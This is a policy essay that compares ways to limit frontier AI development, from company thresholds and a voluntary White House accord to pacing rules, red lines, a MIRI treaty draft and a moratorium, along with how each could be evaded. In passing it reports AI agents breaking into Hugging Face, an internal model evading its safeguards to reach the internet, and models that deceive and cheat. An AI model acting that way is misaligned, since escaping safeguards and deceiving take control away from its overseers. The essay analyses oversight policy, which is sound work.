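Citizens would not need to take power back from AI systems if developers had stopped in time. A limit that makes developers stop has to work like the safety brake on a lift. When the car exceeds a set speed, a device detects it and clamps the brakes onto the rails. The set speed is well below one that would kill the passengers, the brake works without anyone having to make a decision, and nobody inside can switch it off. A limit on AI would likewise need a measurable trigger short of the point of no return, a way to detect when a developer reaches it, and an automatic response, and it would have to be hard to evade.

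Weakness in one of these has to be offset by strength in another. In the earlier example, a dangerous ability doubles every six months. If testers check for it every three months and stopping takes another month, it can grow by a factor of about 1.6 between the last reassuring test and the stop. If the tests also miss half of what a model can do, developers have to set the trigger below a third of the dangerous level, and they have to guess what that level is.

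### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Most leading AI companies have policies that name dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model must have before work on it continues. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these policies if-then commitments and compares them to the rough first version of a product. They are often vague, but he thinks critics should worry more about whether companies keep revising them. He may be right that rough rules are the best available, since mature risk research could take decades. But improving safeguards by trial and error works only if people survive the early errors.

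Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause some of its research and tell the other developers, who would pause similar work. They would all resume once adequate precautions were in place. This would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of stopping, but it relies on developers to report their own failures, and competition law may forbid rivals to agree to stop.

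Thresholds have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices significant help with chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards in its policy. In 2026 it held back a more powerful model, Mythos, from February to June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is otherwise scathing about Anthropic.

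OpenAI's policy includes a rule for stopping development. Its framework defines "critical" cyber capability roughly as the ability to break into many well-defended systems without human help. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes a passage saying that above that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that it had reached this level. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work.

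Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that the September delay came after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. If so, training stopped because of that incident and not because of the threshold, though the delay looks like the threshold taking effect a month late. The rule also leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. It does not settle whether "cannot rule out" counts as crossing the line, and OpenAI writes the safeguards that must be completed before the halt ends.

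Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic continued to develop models. At the end of November it announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

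A company can also rewrite its policy, or include an exception from the start. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The exception is understandable, since stopping alone might hand the lead to a more reckless developer. But it also means a company is most likely to relax the limit when competition is fiercest, which is when people most need it.

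Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that companies already have incentives to make their systems safe. This is true for ordinary failures, because customers leave a product that wipes their files. The incentive is weaker for catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, even if it causes $10 trillion of damage, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to sue it in. Even when the incentive is strong, a company can fail to prevent harm. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent the Hugging Face break-in but still missed the warnings.

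The media scholar David Karpf objects that AI firms cannot police themselves. Even Amodei accepts much of this. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The White House nevertheless relied on self-regulation in September 2026. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

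- systems that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking into things
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks as well
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems

These are sensible precautions, and the outside check improves on companies assessing themselves. But the accord doesn't specify any ability at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method, so six companies could each pass a different audit. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism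 and self-policing.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants pacing, which means slowing but not stopping the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026 he proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and speed limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China.

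He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security. Covering internal use matters because a rule about public release would not have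 reached the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running in a company's own tests.

The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期*, 2026). Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait of its own.

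The length of the wait between generations matters a great deal if AI research accelerates. Suppose the first new generation takes six months to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would then take about 12 months. A 14-day wait would stretch this to about 16 months, and a 90-day wait to about 39. However fast the machines became, a company observing the longer wait could complete at most about four generations a year, and people would have three months to examine each one.

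But the rule limits the number of steps, not their size. A company could save its improvements for one large jump, use a model before its training was officially complete, or call a big advance a small one. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which work qualifies. The blogger also doubts that anyone outside can verify the six-week delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date. A prospectus filed in October had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes the delay happened, because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk, but investors are relying on the company's word about how it used the time.

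Embedded evaluators are supposed to answer this objection, because someone with an employee's access could see when training began and what the new model was doing in its first two weeks. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet given evaluators everything they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a company could meet a legal duty to report risks with a document written only for that purpose. He thinks Anthropic has already shown how, by writing one safety framework for a Californian law and keeping another as its real policy. Evaluators could also detect a violation without having the power to stop it, so Amodei's plan depends heavily on Congress granting that power.

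OpenAI's proposal focuses on what would trigger a limit. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much better their monitoring must be before they cross each threshold. Eight days later OpenAI proposed that one of the measures be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. The score changes smoothly during training, so developers would know when they were approaching a limit. But it doesn't directly measure whether a model could escape. Developers can also make a model much better at hacking by rewarding it for successful attacks, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other tests, which would have to catch such cases.

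Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, objects that limits would benefit the companies already in the lead. Anthropic has tried to address this objection by exempting small firms. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations (basic calculations) and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt universities and start-ups, but not a challenger that had just grown past those thresholds. Such a challenger could afford a three-month wait less easily than Anthropic, which had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest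 AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds were also buying them that day.

On the other hand, a wait that applies only to frontier models slows the leaders most and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. Dorsey's objection is much stronger against licences and expensive audits than against a speed limit.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban such AI permanently.

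### Would China comply?

WPXI reports that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers waited 90 days after each generation and equally fast Chinese developers did not, a six-month lead would disappear after two waits and a year's lead after four. American developers could therefore delay once and stay ahead, but a permanent speed limit would eliminate their lead unless something slowed Chinese developers too.

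Amodei's answer is to restrict China's supply of advanced chips, protect models from theft and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. This might preserve the lead for a while, but it makes his third step harder, because he is asking the Chinese government to cooperate while trying to hold back its industry. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Romero concluded that a slowdown would not happen, since Trump had rejected it as well.

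That may be too pessimistic. Amodei notes that the White House has since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments had already agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither agreement slows AI development, but a hotline is one of the things players in RAND's exercise found missing. Governments that share accident reports will also find it easier to agree on what counts as an accident.

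More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want the ability to slow down later and are not asking anyone to slow down now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. American inspectors would learn how to check compliance with a limit before they had to do so in China, and Chinese officials could see that American companies were obeying it.

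### An agreement with inspectors

In September 2025, more than 300 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched at the United Nations. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things nobody may do with AI, with robust enforcement. Its examples include giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human permission, and building systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them.

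The organisers endorse none of these lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That made it easier to collect signatures, but the definitions are the hard part. A rule against systems that cannot be switched off is clear in principle, but the July agents ran on machines OpenAI could switch off, and a shutdown test on a cooperative model would show little about one that resisted. The organisers want national regulators to issue licences and an international body, like the one for nuclear energy, to carry out inspections. Since the launch they have held workshops and met diplomats from over twenty countries, but they list no agreement so far.

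MIRI published a draft of what such an agreement might contain in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, while people go on using existing AI. Its trigger is computing power, which inspectors can count without understanding the model:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. That is roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.
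- Developers must declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must register it and keep it in a monitored facility.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one, so the exemption for small owners is fairly safe. But somebody who hid 80 chips, worth a few million dollars, could reach the upper limit in a year. The chips would use as much electricity as 80 or 90 American homes, which no satellite would detect. To finish in a year, a run a thousand times larger would need about 80,000 chips and 100 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore miss small violations and still catch the ones most likely to produce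 something more powerful than today's models.

This holds only while training requires many chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, about 110 chips could do the work of 80,000 after six years. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Checking compliance with such a ban is far harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work out a better method on a whiteboard. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and the ban would cover much ordinary computer science.

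Under the draft, members would first respond to a violation with measures such as sanctions, and could eventually disable a country's data centres. This makes the draft the only one of these designs with a serious way to deal with a government that refuses to join, but enforcing it could start a war. MIRI also admits that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets and financial markets would suffer. It considers these drawbacks smaller than the risks of racing to superintelligence, and it acknowledged in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will.

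### Stopping without a date

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, urges an indefinite moratorium on developing more powerful AI.

When rules set a series of thresholds and permit everything below each one, companies compete to reach the next threshold first, and the people setting the thresholds have to know where the last safe point is. Halting now doesn't require that knowledge, but if the dangerous point is far away, everyone gives up years of safe progress.

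A moratorium also has to define which computer programs it covers. Casar's phrase, AI too powerful for humans to control, describes the right thing to avoid, but nobody can check for it in advance. A regulator who waited until a system proved uncontrollable would be acting after the threshold had been crossed. A workable ban would have to use something like MIRI's count of operations, and would need much the same inspectors.

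Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him to separate these reasons and, if China is the main obstacle, to say he would welcome a halt that included China. If Amodei would oppose even that halt, his case depends on his confidence that AI can be made safe, and Mowshowitz does not think he has explained the basis for that confidence.

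| Design | Trigger | Who checks | What follows | Easiest way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Dangerous abilities in tests | Mostly the company | Safeguards, occasionally a halt | Reinterpret or rewrite the policy |
| White House accord | None | Company, outside auditor, board | Company fixes the problem | Choose a lenient auditor |
| Amodei's proposals | Abilities, and each big advance | Embedded evaluators, agencies | A wait, or a block | Relabel the work, or move abroad |
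| International red lines | Prohibited uses and behaviour, still undefined | National regulators, international body | Penalties | Exploit vague definitions |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Operations used in training | International inspectors | Sanctions, ultimately force | Hidden chips and better methods |
| Indefinite moratorium | Any more powerful AI | Would need similar inspectors | Development stays halted | As for MIRI's draft |

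Governments are furthest from adopting the designs that would be hardest to evade. Different designs could still be combined. Evaluators inside companies could start work now, and a register of large chip clusters would help a government that wanted a 90-day wait as well as one that later wanted a halt.

### Could the limit become permanent?

A limit meant to preserve people's options could take some away. MIRI's draft agreement would gather most of the world's AI chips into monitored buildings. Inspectors who only watched the chips would have limited power, but a government that seized the buildings, or an agency that could decide who used them, would control most of the world's AI after everyone else had given theirs up. MIRI concedes that its agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course creates more. It would help to split the work among several countries,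 so that those who count the chips cannot also use them.

The other danger is stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed why a world that stops advancing forever while some danger remains is eventually doomed. A moratorium might become permanent without anyone choosing that. The agency enforcing it would have staff and a budget to defend, and companies selling older models would welcome the lack of new competing ones. Researchers would retrain for other work, and each year fewer people would have a direct interest in lifting the moratorium.

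Even so, most limits would be much easier to undo than an escape by a hostile AI system. The published research and the chip factories would still exist. Japan's domains rearmed within about fifteen years of deciding that they needed modern guns. The larger problem may be resuming too suddenly. If the world's computing power doubled every year during a five-year halt, a developer could start again with 32 times as much as before and skip the intermediate models that people might have learned from. Raising the limit in stages would avoid this but would lengthen the delay.

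Legislators who worry that a law will become permanent often give it an expiry date. American experience with such dates is discouraging, both where laws were extended and where they lapsed. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers, 16 of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, and nobody had to show that it was no longer needed.

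Regular reviews involve the same trade-off. If an annual review has a 20% chance of lifting a limit that has become unnecessary, the limit lasts another five years on average, or fifty if the chance is 2%. Reviewers can also lift a limit that people still need. If the chance of that is 2% at each review, the chance that it happens at least once in twenty years is about one in three, and a single mistake may be irreversible.

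This suggests giving different parts of a law different defaults. A limit on an irreversible step should stay in place until reviewers find that stated conditions have been met, because an unnecessary year of delay does less harm than a premature release. Emergency powers, such as the power to seize data centres, should lapse unless legislators renew them. The conditions for lifting the limit have to be specific enough for somebody to meet them. Requiring that a system be "proven safe" would amount to a permanent ban, but researchers could work towards a condition such as "evaluators can detect sabotage in nine out of ten planted cases". The reviewers' jobs should not depend on what they find.

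Anthropic's June framework calls for a review of its criteria at least once a year, and Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Differences between states would let people compare stricter and looser rules, but when a danger crosses borders, the outcome may depend on the loosest rule.

An international agreement is harder to keep reversible. A country that comes to think the limit is pointless needs some way to leave, but a government that wants to race for superintelligence would leave the same way. Under MIRI's draft, members could act against any country that trained forbidden models, so a country that left to resume training might be treated like one that had never joined. Removing that threat would weaken the limit, but while it remains, a country could leave safely only by persuading the others.
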